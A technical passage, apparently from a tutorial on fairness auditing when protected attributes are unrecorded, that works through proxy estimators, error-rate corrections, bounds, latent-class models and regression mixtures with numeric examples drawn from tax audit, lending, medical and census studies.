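To check the signs, Elzayn and colleagues matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Both covariances were positive and statistically significant (p < 0.01). The matched voters are not a random sample of American taxpayers, but the researchers needed only the signs from this sample, not the size of the disparity. They found similar results after reweighting the sample to resemble the country and in voter records from six other states.

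They then applied both estimators to about 148 million returns for 2014, using BIFSG probabilities. The last column is the audit rate for taxpayers of all races.

| | Weighted estimate (points) | Regression estimate (points) | Audit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All taxpayers | 0.81 | 1.34 | 0.53% |
| Claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit | 1.95 | 2.89 | 1.44% |
| Other taxpayers | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.31% |

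The IRS thus audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The disparity was much larger among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports workers with low and middle incomes. For taxpayers who did not claim the credit, the North Carolina data were not enough to determine the sign of the second covariance. The true disparity among non-claimants in the matched sample was slightly larger than the regression estimate, so 0.18 may not be an upper limit.

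These figures are demographic disparities and do not compare people who under-reported the same amount of tax. For that comparison, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers to estimate how under-reporting varied by race. Among claimants of the credit, they estimated higher audit rates for Black taxpayers at every level of under-reporting. Selection of claimants for audit is largely automated and does not use race. In simulations, a rule targeting overclaimed credits selected Black claimants more often than others, whereas a rule targeting the largest total of unpaid tax selected them less often.

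A labelled sample can also be much smaller than the one from North Carolina. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) describes a test with 150,000 people, of whom only 1,500 had a recorded race. The researchers checked the covariances on those 1,500 and then calculated the two estimates for everyone.

### Bounds on a regression coefficient

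Regression audits need bounds on a coefficient, with other features held fixed. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) derives such bounds for any regression that includes a hidden two-valued label. The paper is written for researchers who use large language models to label text, for example as toxic or harmless, but the mathematics also applies to inferred group membership.

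Suppose the hidden label is 1 for members of the favoured group and 0 for others, so that its coefficient is the group gap, 2γ. To calculate this gap, the auditor needs the averages, variances and covariances of all the variables. The data supply everything except the averages of the label itself, of the label times each feature, and of the label times the outcome. These averages all depend on one unknown function, η, the probability that somebody with a given inferred label, features and outcome belongs to the favoured group.

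If η could be anything between 0 and 1, the data would reveal nothing about the group's size. The auditor therefore adds limits on the labelling errors, for example that the method correctly labels at least 80 per cent of each group. Each limit is a linear constraint on η. The coefficient itself is

E[ṽη] / D

where ṽ is what remains of the outcome after a regression on the other features, and D is the variation in the hidden label that those features do not explain. D depends only on the group's size and its average features. Once the auditor fixes these at some possible values, a linear program can test whether a given coefficient is compatible with the data. Repeating this over all possible values gives the full range.

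Unlike the correction for attenuation, this approach allows the errors to be related to the outcome. The next table shows how wide the resulting bounds are in the simplest case, with no other features. Two groups of equal size have approval rates of 70 and 40 per cent, a gap of 30 points, and the labels are wrong at random. The auditor knows how accurate the labels are, but not that the errors are random.

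| Labels of each kind that are right | Gap between inferred groups | Gaps compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18 | −22 to 58 |
| 90% | 24 | 4 to 44 |
| 95% | 27 | 17 to 37 |
| 99% | 29.4 | 27.4 to 31.4 |

When the labels are 80 per cent accurate, the figures are the same as for the Archers and Bells, and the range includes both BIRDiE's 30 points and the weighted estimate of 10.8. In this example, labels must be nearly 90 per cent accurate for the auditor to rule out a gap of zero. BIFSG's labels for North Carolina voters were 81 per cent accurate.

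### Correcting the counts with known error rates

A sample of people whose group and outcome are both known lets an auditor replace such assumptions with measurements. The simplest method is to calculate the gap from the sample alone, but with 200 people from each group and approval rates of 70 and 40 per cent, the margin of error is about 9 points either way. Using the sample to measure the labelling errors, then correcting the results for the whole file, is often better.

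Suppose a lender approved 1,000 applicants and rejected 1,000. Its auditor uses a method that labels 60 per cent of group b correctly and mislabels 10 per cent of group a as b.

| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| True members of b | 300 | 500 |
| Members of b labelled b | 180 | 300 |
| Members of a labelled b | 70 | 50 |
| Total labelled b | 250 | 350 |

The true approval rates are 58.3 per cent for group a and 37.5 per cent for group b, a disparity of 20.8 points. The inferred labels give rates of 53.6 and 41.7 per cent, a disparity of 11.9 points.

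Let s be the share of b labelled correctly, f the share of a mislabelled as b, and q the true share of b among the approved. The share labelled b is then sq + f(1 − q), which gives

q = (share labelled b − f) / (s − f)

For approved applicants this is (0.25 − 0.10) / 0.50 = 30 per cent, and for rejected applicants it is (0.35 − 0.10) / 0.50 = 50 per cent. Both percentages are correct, so the disparity calculated from them is also correct.

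With more than two groups, the auditor needs a confusion matrix that gives the share of each true group receiving each label. Multiplying the true group totals by this matrix gives the labelled totals, so multiplying the labelled totals by its inverse recovers the true ones. If the method labels two groups almost identically, the matrix is nearly singular, and inverting it turns small sampling errors into very large ones.

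The correction fails if error rates differ between approved and rejected applicants and the auditor ignores this. Suppose the method correctly labels 50 per cent of the approved members of b and 70 per cent of the rejected ones, because the rejected more often live in segregated areas. It now labels 220 approved and 400 rejected applicants as b, and correctly labels 62.5 per cent of b overall. A correction based on that average gives the right total of 800 members of b, but places only 229 of them among the approved. The estimated disparity is 35.7 points, further from the truth than the uncorrected figure.

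Using separate error rates for each outcome restores the right answer. The labelled sample must include outcomes, and enough people in each combination of group and outcome. If it contains only 50 approved members of b, the margin of error on the 50 per cent is about 14 percentage points either way. When an algorithm makes the decisions, the auditor can also run it on labelled people who never applied, provided that their records contain the inputs it needs. But the error rates will be right only if these people resemble the applicants.

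Knowing the exact error rates is much more useful than knowing only a limit on them. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer use 1,000 texts, of which experts judged 65 per cent to be toxic. The language model GPT-4 labelled 56.2 per cent toxic, correctly identifying 79.5 per cent of the toxic texts and 87.1 per cent of the harmless ones. With these rates, the formula gives (0.562 − 0.129) / (0.795 − 0.129) = 65 per cent, which necessarily matches the experts' figure because the rates come from the same texts. If the researcher knows only that the model is at least this accurate, the toxic share could be from 49.7 to 70.7 per cent. Allowing for sampling error in the accuracy figures widens the range to between 46.8 and 74.4 per cent.

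### Estimating totals without labelling individuals

In the lender example with constant error rates, 440 of the 2,000 labels are wrong, but the corrected totals are exactly right. Machine-learning researchers call the task of estimating such totals quantification, and the correction above is one of its basic methods. An auditor of approvals needs only the total approved and the total rejected in each group.

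Other quantification methods work with probabilities. If a classifier learned from a sample in which half the people belonged to b, but b makes up only a tenth of the approved applicants, it will overestimate those applicants' probabilities of belonging to b. An EM algorithm similar to BIRDiE's can correct these probabilities by alternately estimating b's share and updating each person's probability.

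This assumes that members of b have the same mix of names, addresses and other features in both samples, and that only the size of the group differs. The assumption fails for the lender whose rejected applicants live in more segregated areas, unless the auditor trains a separate classifier for each outcome.

### Combining a small labelled sample with a large file

Semi-supervised methods use a few complete records to learn how to fill in the rest. Gao and Gronsbell developed one for medical audits in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025). In these audits, hospitals record the patient's group, but experts have to read the file to establish the outcome. Labelling one discharge summary can take ten minutes.

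Gao and Gronsbell's method fits a regression to the labelled patients to predict the missing outcome from the audited model's output and other patient information, then averages the predictions over the unlabelled patients in each group. They prove that the estimates approach the true values as the sample grows, even if the regression has the wrong form. If the form is right, the estimates are also more precise than those from the labelled patients alone. In an audit of a model that identifies depression from health records, the method reduced the variance by up to 64 per cent. To match that reduction with labels alone, the hospital would need almost three times as many labelled patients.

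Auditors in lending have the opposite problem, because they know the outcome but not the group. They can still use the large file for precision and the labelled sample to remove bias. Suppose the weighted estimate for a lender's whole file is 18.4 points. In a random sample with recorded groups, the weighted estimate is 17.6 and the disparity calculated from the recorded groups is 9.5. The auditor subtracts the difference of 8.1 from 18.4 and gets 10.3. If the proxies are good, the two sample figures tend to rise and fall together, so their difference varies less from sample to sample than the disparity does. If the proxies are poor, the correction adds noise and the auditor may do better with the sample alone.

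### When volunteers mislead

Gao and Gronsbell assume that the labelled records are a random sample, but an organisation that asks people to state their race gets labels only from those who choose to answer. The lender discussed earlier has 300 approved and 500 rejected applicants from group b, and 700 approved and 500 rejected from group a. If 20 per cent of the rejected applicants from group b reply, and 40 per cent of all other applicants do, the results are as follows.

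| | Approved who reply | Rejected who reply | Approval rate among replies | True approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 280 | 200 | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Group b | 120 | 100 | 54.5% | 37.5% |

The disparity appears to be 3.8 points instead of 20.8. More replies of the same kind would not correct this estimate. Giving extra weight to the replies of rejected applicants would also leave it at 3.8, because this raises the weight of both groups' rejected members equally.

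Relying on volunteers does less harm if willingness to reply depends only on group, because the approval rate within each group is still right. If willingness depends only on the outcome, reweighting by outcome corrects the estimate. The danger arises when, as in the table, a bad outcome discourages one group from replying more than the other. To guard against this, an auditor can draw a random sample and make repeated efforts to reach everyone in it, or match the file to an outside source such as a voter register. Matching is also incomplete; Elzayn and colleagues found a unique match for 47 per cent of records.

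### Limits on hidden differences in error rates

Some audits test whether an algorithm makes more mistakes for one group than for another. Equalized odds requires its true positive rate (the share of real cases it detects) and its false positive rate (the share of other people it wrongly flags) to be the same in both groups. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2023), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, calculate how large a violation could be when the auditor has only a prediction of each person's group. The calculation requires the error rate of those predictions, which the auditor can estimate from a labelled sample even if it doesn't record outcomes.

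Suppose the errors are equally common in both directions, so that a share u of all people belong to group 0 but have the label 1, and the same share belong to group 1 but have the label 0. Their limit on the true positive rate gap then becomes

largest possible gap = |gap between predicted groups| + u(1/r₁ + 1/r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the shares of all people who are real cases and have the label 1 or 0. If each is 25 per cent and u is 1 per cent, the second term is 8 points. An algorithm with a gap of 2 points between the predicted groups could therefore have a true gap of 10, although 98 per cent of the labels are right. This would happen if all the mislabelled people were real cases and the algorithm detected those from one group and missed those from the other.

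The formula requires the number of people mislabelled in each direction to be no larger than either the number of cases detected or the number missed in each predicted group. An auditor can check this without knowing anyone's true group. In a test on public health insurance in California, the predictor of sex was very accurate, but the corresponding condition for false positives still failed because the algorithm produced so few false positives.

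Bharti and colleagues also tested the method on chest X-rays, using one model to predict whether an image showed any abnormality and a second to predict the patient's sex. The second model was wrong for 2.3 per cent of images. The largest possible gap in true positive rates was about 10 points. They then adjusted the first model's predictions to minimise this limit, which reduced it to 6 points but slightly lowered accuracy.

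Equalising the error rates of the predicted groups reduced the limit less, because the sex labels were wrong about twice as often in one direction as in the other. In a simulation with more uneven errors, it raised the limit for false positives. But a smaller limit does not guarantee a smaller gap. Bharti and colleagues acknowledge that equalising the predicted groups could perform better when measured by true sex, but an auditor without the true labels could not tell.

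### Keeping inferred labels private

Auditors who infer race create sensitive information that the organisation did not have, and some of it is wrong. Elzayn and colleagues limited who could see it. Treasury economists did the steps that needed names and addresses, and gave the other researchers anonymised results. The match with voter records took place in a separate, restricted environment, and all analyses excluded information on voting and party.

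An organisation can go further by keeping proxies and outcomes on separate systems and releasing only totals for each group. Quantification suits this arrangement because the auditor never needs an individual label. Totals can still expose individuals if somebody asks for enough of them. Suppose the proxy probabilities of a branch's 400 customers add up to 132.4, and the same query a day later, after one customer has left, gives 131.5. Anyone who knows who left can work out that this customer's probability was 0.9. A rule against reporting on fewer than 100 people would not prevent this.

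Adding random noise to each answer makes such subtraction unreliable. But if the noise is fresh each time, someone can repeat the query and average the answers, so the system must also limit the number of queries or add more noise as they accumulate. The noise affects estimates for small groups most, and their disparities are already the hardest to measure.

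## Finding latent classes in the recorded features

All the methods so far need data that link people to groups, such as a census table of surnames or a sample of people who have stated their group. An auditor without such data can still search for groups in the recorded features. If two groups differ in working hours, leave and benefits, certain combinations of these features will be more common than they would be if the features were independent.

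The usual tool is the latent-class model. It assumes that everyone belongs to one of a few unobserved classes, that the class affects how likely each feature is, and that the features are independent within a class. Any association between features in the whole dataset then comes from mixing the classes.

Take a firm whose personnel file has three yes-or-no features. A fifth of employees belong to class A and the rest to class B.

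| | Class A | Class B | All employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works part-time | 80% | 20% | 32% |
| Has taken long leave | 70% | 20% | 30% |
| Claims childcare vouchers | 50% | 10% | 18% |

The auditor sees only the last column and how often the features occur together. For example, 14.4 per cent of employees both work part-time and have taken long leave. If the two were unrelated, the figure would be 9.6 per cent.

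### Why two features are not enough

Two yes-or-no features divide the employees into four cells. The four shares add up to 100 per cent, so the data supply three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns: the size of class A, and the probability of each feature in each class. Many sets of values therefore fit equally well. These two descriptions of part-time work and long leave produce exactly the same four shares:

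| Class A's share of employees | Part-time in A and B | Long leave in A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% and 20% | 70% and 20% |
| 50% | 56% and 8% | 50% and 10% |

A third feature raises the number of cells to eight, which give seven independent numbers. The number of unknowns also rises to seven, and usually only one description fits.

### Recovering the classes from three features

Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, solve these equations for classifiers whose accuracy nobody knows. Recorded features can take the place of the classifiers. Let p be class A's share and dᵢ the probability of feature i in class A minus its probability in class B. With features coded as 0 or 1,

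covariance of features i and j = p(1 − p)dᵢdⱼ

third-order moment = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)d₁d₂d₃

The third-order moment is the average product of the three features' deviations from their means. In the firm, the covariance is 0.048 between part-time and leave, 0.0384 between part-time and vouchers, and 0.032 between leave and vouchers. The third-order moment is 0.01152.

Each covariance is the product of two of the quantities sᵢ = dᵢ√(p(1 − p)). Therefore s₁² = 0.048 × 0.0384 / 0.032 = 0.0576, so s₁ = 0.24. The same method gives s₂ = 0.20 and s₃ = 0.16.

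Dividing the third-order moment by s₁s₂s₃ gives t = 1.5, which depends only on p. Solving for p gives 1 − 2p = t/√(4 + t²) = 0.6, so class A makes up 20 per cent of employees. The two classes' rates of part-time work differ by 0.24/0.4 = 0.6, or 60 percentage points. Since the overall rate is 32 per cent, 80 per cent of class A and 20 per cent of class B work part-time.

Taking the negative square root for all three sᵢ gives p = 0.8, which is the same solution with the names A and B exchanged. Jaffe and colleagues choose between the two solutions by assuming that most of their classifiers do better than chance. An auditor cannot make a similar assumption because personnel features have no correct direction.

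Third-order moments are also hard to estimate precisely. With 1,000 employees, the standard error of the third-order moment of 0.01152 would be about 0.003. If the auditor already knows the size of the class, the covariances are enough, and the third-order moment can be used to check the model.

### The general condition

The fullest treatment is by Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*. Building on a theorem by Joseph Kruskal, they prove that three features with κ₁, κ₂ and κ₃ levels generally identify r classes if

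min(r, κ₁) + min(r, κ₂) + min(r, κ₃) ≥ 2r + 2

Three yes-or-no features just meet this condition for two classes, because 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. With more than three features, one can combine them into three blocks and treat each block as one feature with many levels. Five yes-or-no features are then enough for three or four classes.

The result is "generic", meaning that its exceptions make up a vanishingly small part of all possible cases. One exception is when a feature is equally common in both classes. If A and B claimed childcare vouchers at the same rate, voucher claims would not help distinguish the classes, and the auditor would have only two useful features. Exact equality is unlikely, but near-equality makes the estimates very imprecise. The theorem also assumes that the number of classes is known.

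A latent class model may not have a unique solution even when the data supply more numbers than the model has unknowns. Two features with four levels each supply 15 numbers for the 13 unknowns of a two-class model, but a table of two features never determines the classes uniquely. Four yes-or-no features supply 15 numbers for the 14 unknowns of a three-class model, and Leo Goodman showed that infinitely many solutions still fit.

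*Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026) uses the theorem to design a latent attribute. The method edits training data so that a recorded sensitive attribute can affect the outcome only through features that a policy allows. In one example, the policy bars a university from awarding scholarships based on test scores, because family background affects the scores. But high scores can also reflect resilience, which the data does not record. The method represents resilience with a latent class that affects both the barred features and academic success.

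To identify the class, Zheng and colleagues divide the relevant barred features into two blocks, remove the direct links between the blocks and use the outcome as a third block. At least two of the three blocks must have as many levels as the latent class has categories. Zheng and colleagues also require the class to be independent of the recorded sensitive attribute, so it is not a hidden protected group. The theorem cannot show that the class represents resilience rather than, for example, interest in the subject.

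### Lin and Booth's procedure

*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Lin and Booth, 2026) uses latent classes as a proxy for an unrecorded protected group. Its procedure is meant to produce predictions that depend little on the group, so it corrects a model rather than auditing one.

They start with features that may depend on the group and fit a mixture by the EM algorithm. For continuous features, each class has a bell curve with its own mean, and all classes share the same covariance matrix. For categorical features, each class has its own probability for every level. The result is a probability that person i belongs to class k:

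âᵢₖ = pₖfₖ(xᵢ) / Σ pₗfₗ(xᵢ)

Here pₖ is the share of class k, fₖ(xᵢ) is how likely a member of that class is to have person i's features, and the sum runs over all classes. For an employee in the firm who works part-time and has taken long leave but claims no vouchers, the products pₖfₖ(xᵢ) are 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.056 for A and 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.029 for B, so the probability of class A is 66 per cent.

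Irrelevant features add noise, so Lin and Booth also propose a screening step. They fit a separate mixture to each candidate feature or small set of features and complete the procedure with each. For a continuous outcome, they keep the mixture whose final predictions correlate best with the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, they compute the "mean distance", the difference between the classes' average outcomes, giving more weight to people whose class is more certain. They then choose the mixture with the smallest distance or balance distance against accuracy. Screening one feature at a time makes sense only for continuous features, because a single categorical feature cannot identify any classes, while the bell-curve assumption lets a single continuous feature identify them.

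Next they regress every feature on the class probabilities and keep the residuals, u, which are uncorrelated with those probabilities. The final model is

ŷ = β₀ + âᵀα + uᵀβ

The method fits the regression model by least squares, requiring the class probabilities to explain at most a share ε of the variation in the predictions. Setting ε to zero removes the class term, and setting it to one removes the constraint. For a yes-or-no outcome, the method uses logistic regression with a penalty on the association between predictions and class probabilities. If there are very many features, a selection method called SEMMS first discards most of them.

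Removing the group-related variation can be expensive. In one of their simulations, the group shifts the main predictor by six units, and the features left after the adjustment explain only 13 per cent of the variation in the outcome. Before the adjustment, by their formula, the features explain 97 per cent. (These figures fit a within-group variance of 1, although the paper gives it as 2.)

### What the class adds to a regression audit

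The coefficient α measures the demographic disparity more closely than the group gap. In the salary example with known labels, removing the group averages from experience leaves u, and pay becomes 70 + 5z + 2u + e. The coefficient of 5 implies a difference of 10 between the groups. This is larger than the gap of 6 at equal experience because it includes the pay from the favoured group's extra experience.

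Putting the original features back creates a different problem, because the class probabilities are calculated from those features and contain no further information. If the auditor infers the groups from experience alone, the best possible estimate of z has a correlation of about 0.99 with experience. Regression can separate the two only because the estimate curves slightly with experience. If pay also rises with experience along a slight curve, the auditor will mistake that curve for a group gap. It is therefore safer to look for classes in features that have no legitimate effect on the outcome. The methods in the next section also use the outcome to infer the groups.

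### How often the labels are right

Lin and Booth derive the share of people whose most probable class is the true one, assuming that the auditor knows the mixture exactly. With two bell curves whose means are δ standard deviations apart, their result gives

error rate = p₁Φ(ln(p₂/p₁)/δ − δ/2) + p₂Φ(ln(p₁/p₂)/δ − δ/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For classes of equal size, this is simply Φ(−δ/2).

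| Distance between means (δ) | Error rate, equal classes | Error rate, 80/20 split | Smaller class labelled correctly, 80/20 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 18.6% | 19% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 11.2% | 62% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 5.0% | 85% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 1.7% | 95% |

In the salary example, the groups average 11 and 9 years of experience with a standard deviation of 2, so δ is 1 and classifying employees by experience alone mislabels 31 per cent of them. With an 80/20 split, the same distance gives a lower error rate, mainly because the rule puts nearly everybody in the larger class. Putting everybody in that class would mislabel 20 per cent.

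Lin and Booth also give a distance that guarantees a chosen accuracy. For 95 per cent accuracy, it is 3.3 standard deviations with two equal classes and 4.0 with an 80/20 split. In a simulation of 1,000 people in three classes, the required distance was 4.33, and the error rate was essentially below 5 per cent at that distance and above.

When the features are categorical, an auditor can calculate the accuracy of class assignment by finding the most probable class for each combination of features and adding up the shares of people this classifies correctly. In the firm with three features, the rule assigns anyone with at least two of them to class A. It correctly classifies 89 per cent of all employees and 75 per cent of those in class A.

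### Results on real data

Lin and Booth tested the procedure on three public datasets that record the protected attribute. Adult contains American census records from 1994, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. COMPAS contains criminal records for predicting reoffending, and Arrhythmia contains heart measurements from 452 patients. The next table compares the procedure's labels with those of FairWS, a neural-network method that uses the outcome as well as the features (Zhu and Wang, 2022, *Learning Fair Models without Sensitive Attributes*). The measure is AUC, the probability that a random member of one group gets a higher score than a random member of the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

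| | Hidden attribute | FairWS | Lin and Booth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Gender | 0.76–0.77 | 0.70 |
| COMPAS | Race | 0.57–0.59 | 0.62 |
| Arrhythmia | Gender | 0.63 | 0.57 |

An accuracy of 0.57 is barely better than guessing, though Lin and Booth call it useful but imperfect. Results also depend heavily on the choice of model. Zhu and Wang applied a plain Gaussian mixture to the same three features of Adult as Lin and Booth (age, relationship and marital status) and obtained an AUC of only 0.51.

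The next table shows the accuracy of the final predictions and the gap between groups in percentage points. FairRF, from *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes* (2021), penalises correlation between the predictions and features the user believes are related to the protected attribute. It does not infer groups.

| | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
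| No correction | 85.6% | 8.9 | 68.1% | 17.1 |
| Correction with the true attribute | 84.5% | 5.8 | 67.4% | 12.2 |
| FairRF, rerun by Lin and Booth | 84.6% | 7.5 | 67.6% | 13.5 |
| Lin and Booth | 83.7% | 5.8 | 67.8% | 13.2 |

On Adult, the procedure seems to do as well as a correction that uses everyone's gender, but the two are measured differently. The gaps in the first two rows, which match those in the FairRF paper, are between true groups. For their own method, Lin and Booth report the mean distance, which they define between the estimated classes. The gap between men and women could be larger than the 5.8 points between these imperfectly inferred classes. They acknowledge in their conclusion that errors in the estimated attribute may limit the protection of the true groups. For Arrhythmia, they report only that a stronger penalty reduced the mean distance and gradually increased the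 prediction error.

### When the strongest class is not the protected group

A latent-class model finds the division of the data that best accounts for the associations between features. Suppose an insurer's file records whether customers own a car, own their home and have a garden. Half the customers are rural and half are urban, and half of each group are men. Each feature is present for 80 per cent of rural men, 70 per cent of rural women, 30 per cent of urban men and 20 per cent of urban women, and the features are independent within each of these four groups.

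A model with two classes of equal size, in which each feature occurs with a probability of 75.5 or 24.5 per cent, reproduces the data exactly, so no test of fit could reject it. The resulting labels match rural or urban residence for 84 per cent of customers but gender for only 56 per cent.

Something similar may have happened with Adult. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census Income* page lists "Husband" and "Wife" as values of the relationship feature. According to YData's *census report* (2025), which covers 32,561 of the records, 13,193 of the 21,790 men are husbands and 1,568 of the 10,771 women are wives. A class that identified only whether someone was married would therefore have an AUC of about 0.73 for gender, higher than the 0.70 that Lin and Booth obtained. Treating husbands as men, wives as women and everyone else as unknown would give 0.83.

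Relationship and marital status are also closely related among people of the same gender, which violates the independence assumption. Medical researchers face the same problem when two tests measure the same substance. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* reports that ignoring the dependence can bias the estimated class sizes and error rates. For COMPAS, Lin and Booth dropped one of two columns because both expressed the same risk score. If they had kept both, the strongest class might simply have been people with high scores.

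Lin and Booth's screening does not solve the problem, because it can select a feature unrelated to gender. Suppose one candidate feature produces classes that match men and women, whose approval rates are 70 and 40 per cent. Another produces classes unrelated to gender, each with an approval rate of 55 per cent. The mean distance is 30 points for the first feature and zero for the second. Choosing the smallest distance selects the second feature, so the procedure does not correct the gender gap. The FairRF paper describes a similar difficulty. If its algorithm chose feature weights only to minimise the total penalty, it would put all the weight on the feature least correlated with the predictions. The paper adds a term that spreads the weight more evenly, and it relies on prior knowledge to choose the features.

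Choosing by predictive fit can have the same effect when the fairness constraint is strict, because removing a class that strongly affects the outcome makes predictions much worse, while removing an irrelevant one does not. Lin and Booth's regression simulations do not test for this error, because every clustered feature in them depends on the same hidden group. Even in these simulations, screening tended to choose a feature with no effect on the outcome when the hidden group shifted that feature more than the relevant one.

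In *Bayesian Latent Class Regression with Interpretable Binary Profiles*, Zhou, Gu and Dunson (2026) show that as the number of yes-or-no features grows, a Bayesian mixture model ends up putting every person in a separate class, even if its assumptions are correct. They avoid this by first summarising the features in a small, fixed number of hidden attributes.

A guarantee for inferred groups likewise depends on how closely they match the real ones. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) proves that a model trained on groups it has inferred performs nearly as well as one trained on the true groups, provided that the two sets of groups have similar distributions of features and outcomes. An auditor cannot check this similarity without group labels.

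### Evidence that could name a class

Medical researchers can name their classes more easily. *Accuracy of parasitological and immunological tests for the screening of human schistosomiasis* assumes that one class has the parasitic disease and the other does not. This is plausible because the researchers chose tests that detect the disease, whereas the columns of a personnel file were not chosen to detect gender.

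Published statistics can help identify who is in a class. If class A in the firm with three features consists of women, its size should match the number of women at the firm, and its rates of part-time work and long leave should resemble those of women in similar jobs. A match is weak evidence by itself, since a class of parents of young children might match just as well.

Comparing branches is more informative if the rival explanations predict different results. Suppose women make up 30 per cent of one branch and 60 per cent of another, while parents of young children make up 20 per cent of both. If class A is 20 per cent of each branch, it is more likely to be the parents. When class sizes differ between branches, two features can be enough to identify the classes, because two branches supply six numbers for six unknowns: two class sizes and four feature probabilities. This is the Hui–Walter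 method for diagnostic tests. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* explains that the method requires the tests to be equally accurate in both populations and independent of each other given the true condition.

The most direct evidence comes from asking a random sample of people which group they belong to. Suppose the auditor asks 200 employees about their gender and children.

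| | Employees in sample | Women | Parents of young children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled A | 40 | 24 (60%) | 34 (85%) |
| Labelled B | 160 | 64 (40%) | 10 (6%) |

The class matches parenthood more closely than it matches gender. The auditor could still use it as a proxy for gender and correct the totals as before, but the result would be very imprecise. In the sample, 27 per cent of women and 14 per cent of men have the label A, so an error of one percentage point in the share labelled A would change the estimated share of women by nearly eight points.

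## Recovering groups from the outcomes with a mixture of regressions

A latent-class model may divide the workforce in a way that has nothing to do with pay, so an auditor can instead look for a division that shows up in pay. In a mixture of regressions, each person's pay follows one of several regression equations, and the data do not record which. The simplest version for an audit has two parallel lines, where a year of experience adds the same amount to pay in both groups but the favoured group's line is higher by 2γ. This method needs no surname table, labelled sample or group-related features, but it depends heavily on what the auditor assumes about the noise.

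### What a hidden group does to the residuals

Suppose the auditor in the salary example knows the true intercept and the true value of experience. The residuals, r = 3z + e, are then a mixture of two bell curves centred at 3 and −3. The mixture has the standard deviation of 6.7 and the single hump described earlier.

This blend looks very much like a single bell curve of the same width. Its peak is 1.3 per cent lower and its tails are slightly thinner. Out of 10,000 employees, about 24 have residuals more than 20 away from zero, compared with 29 for a single bell curve.

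Excess kurtosis measures this difference. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. A bell curve has an excess kurtosis of zero, and a flatter curve with thin tails has a negative one. With two equal groups and normal (bell-curve) noise, the fourth powers of the residuals average γ⁴ + 6γ²σ² + 3σ⁴. A single bell curve with the same variance would give 3(γ² + σ²)², which is larger by 2γ⁴. Therefore

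excess kurtosis = −2γ⁴ / (γ² + σ²)²

In the firm this is −162/2,025 = −0.08.

### How many records the missing labels cost

In a sample of n residuals from a single bell curve, the standard error of the excess kurtosis is about √(24/n). The auditor needs 4 × 24 / 0.08² = 15,000 employees for a signal of 0.08 to equal two standard errors, and even then has only about an even chance of detecting it. With group labels, the standard error of the gap is 2σ/√n, so 16 employees are enough for the gap to equal two standard errors.

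| Group gap | Excess kurtosis | Records needed without labels | Without labels, if σ is known | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ/2 | −0.007 | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 64 |
| σ (the salary example) | −0.08 | 15,000 | 130 | 16 |
| 2σ | −0.5 | 380 | 8 | 4 |

Halving the gap from σ to σ/2 multiplies the required sample size by 4 with group labels and by more than 130 without them. All these figures assume that the auditor knows the slopes, and the smallest are only rough estimates.

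The values in the fourth column are much lower because the variance of the residuals is γ² + σ². An auditor who knows that the noise variance is 36 and finds a residual variance of 45 can attribute the other 9 to the hidden group. But the auditor must know the noise variance very accurately. If the firm had only one group and the noise had a standard deviation of 6.7, an auditor who believed it was 6 would find a gap of 6 where none exists.

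Without that knowledge, the auditor can estimate γ from the kurtosis and the variance, but not precisely. With 15,000 employees, two standard errors on either side of −0.08 gives a range from −0.16 to 0, which corresponds to gaps from 7.1 down to zero.

If one group is larger, the residuals are also lopsided. Skewness measures this as the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. If 80 per cent of employees belonged to the favoured group, the gap of 6 would produce a skewness of −0.077, which would be two standard errors from zero in a sample of about 4,100 employees. Kurtosis would be almost no help, because it is zero when the groups split about 79 to 21.

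### From a residual to a label

An employee with a high residual is more likely to belong to the favoured group. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the height of the favoured group's curve at r divided by the height of the other group's curve:

exp(−(r − γ)²/2σ²) / exp(−(r + γ)²/2σ²)

The terms in r² and γ² cancel, which leaves

odds of z = +1 : prior odds × exp(2γr/σ²)

In the firm, 2γ/σ² is 1/6. With even prior odds, an employee who earns 6 more than predicted has odds of 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 73 per cent. At 12 more than predicted, the probability is 88 per cent.

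When the groups are the same size, the best rule labels everyone with a positive residual as favoured. Its accuracy is Φ(γ/σ), the 69 per cent mentioned earlier. Only about 5 per cent of employees have residuals extreme enough to give either label a probability of at least 90 per cent. As with latent classes, 95 per cent accuracy requires the groups to be 3.3 standard deviations apart, which here means a gap of nearly 20. Labelling every employee correctly requires an even larger gap.

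The prior odds can include other information. In this firm, an employee with 12 years of experience has prior odds of 2.7 to 1 of being in the favoured group, because that group is more experienced. The accuracy rises to 76 per cent when we use both experience and pay. Proxy probabilities can also serve as prior odds, as they do in BIRDiE.

### The EM algorithm for two parallel lines

An auditor who knows neither the lines nor the labels can estimate both with an EM algorithm. It starts with guesses for the common slope b, the two intercepts a₊ and a₋, the noise level and the size of the favoured group. It then repeats two steps:

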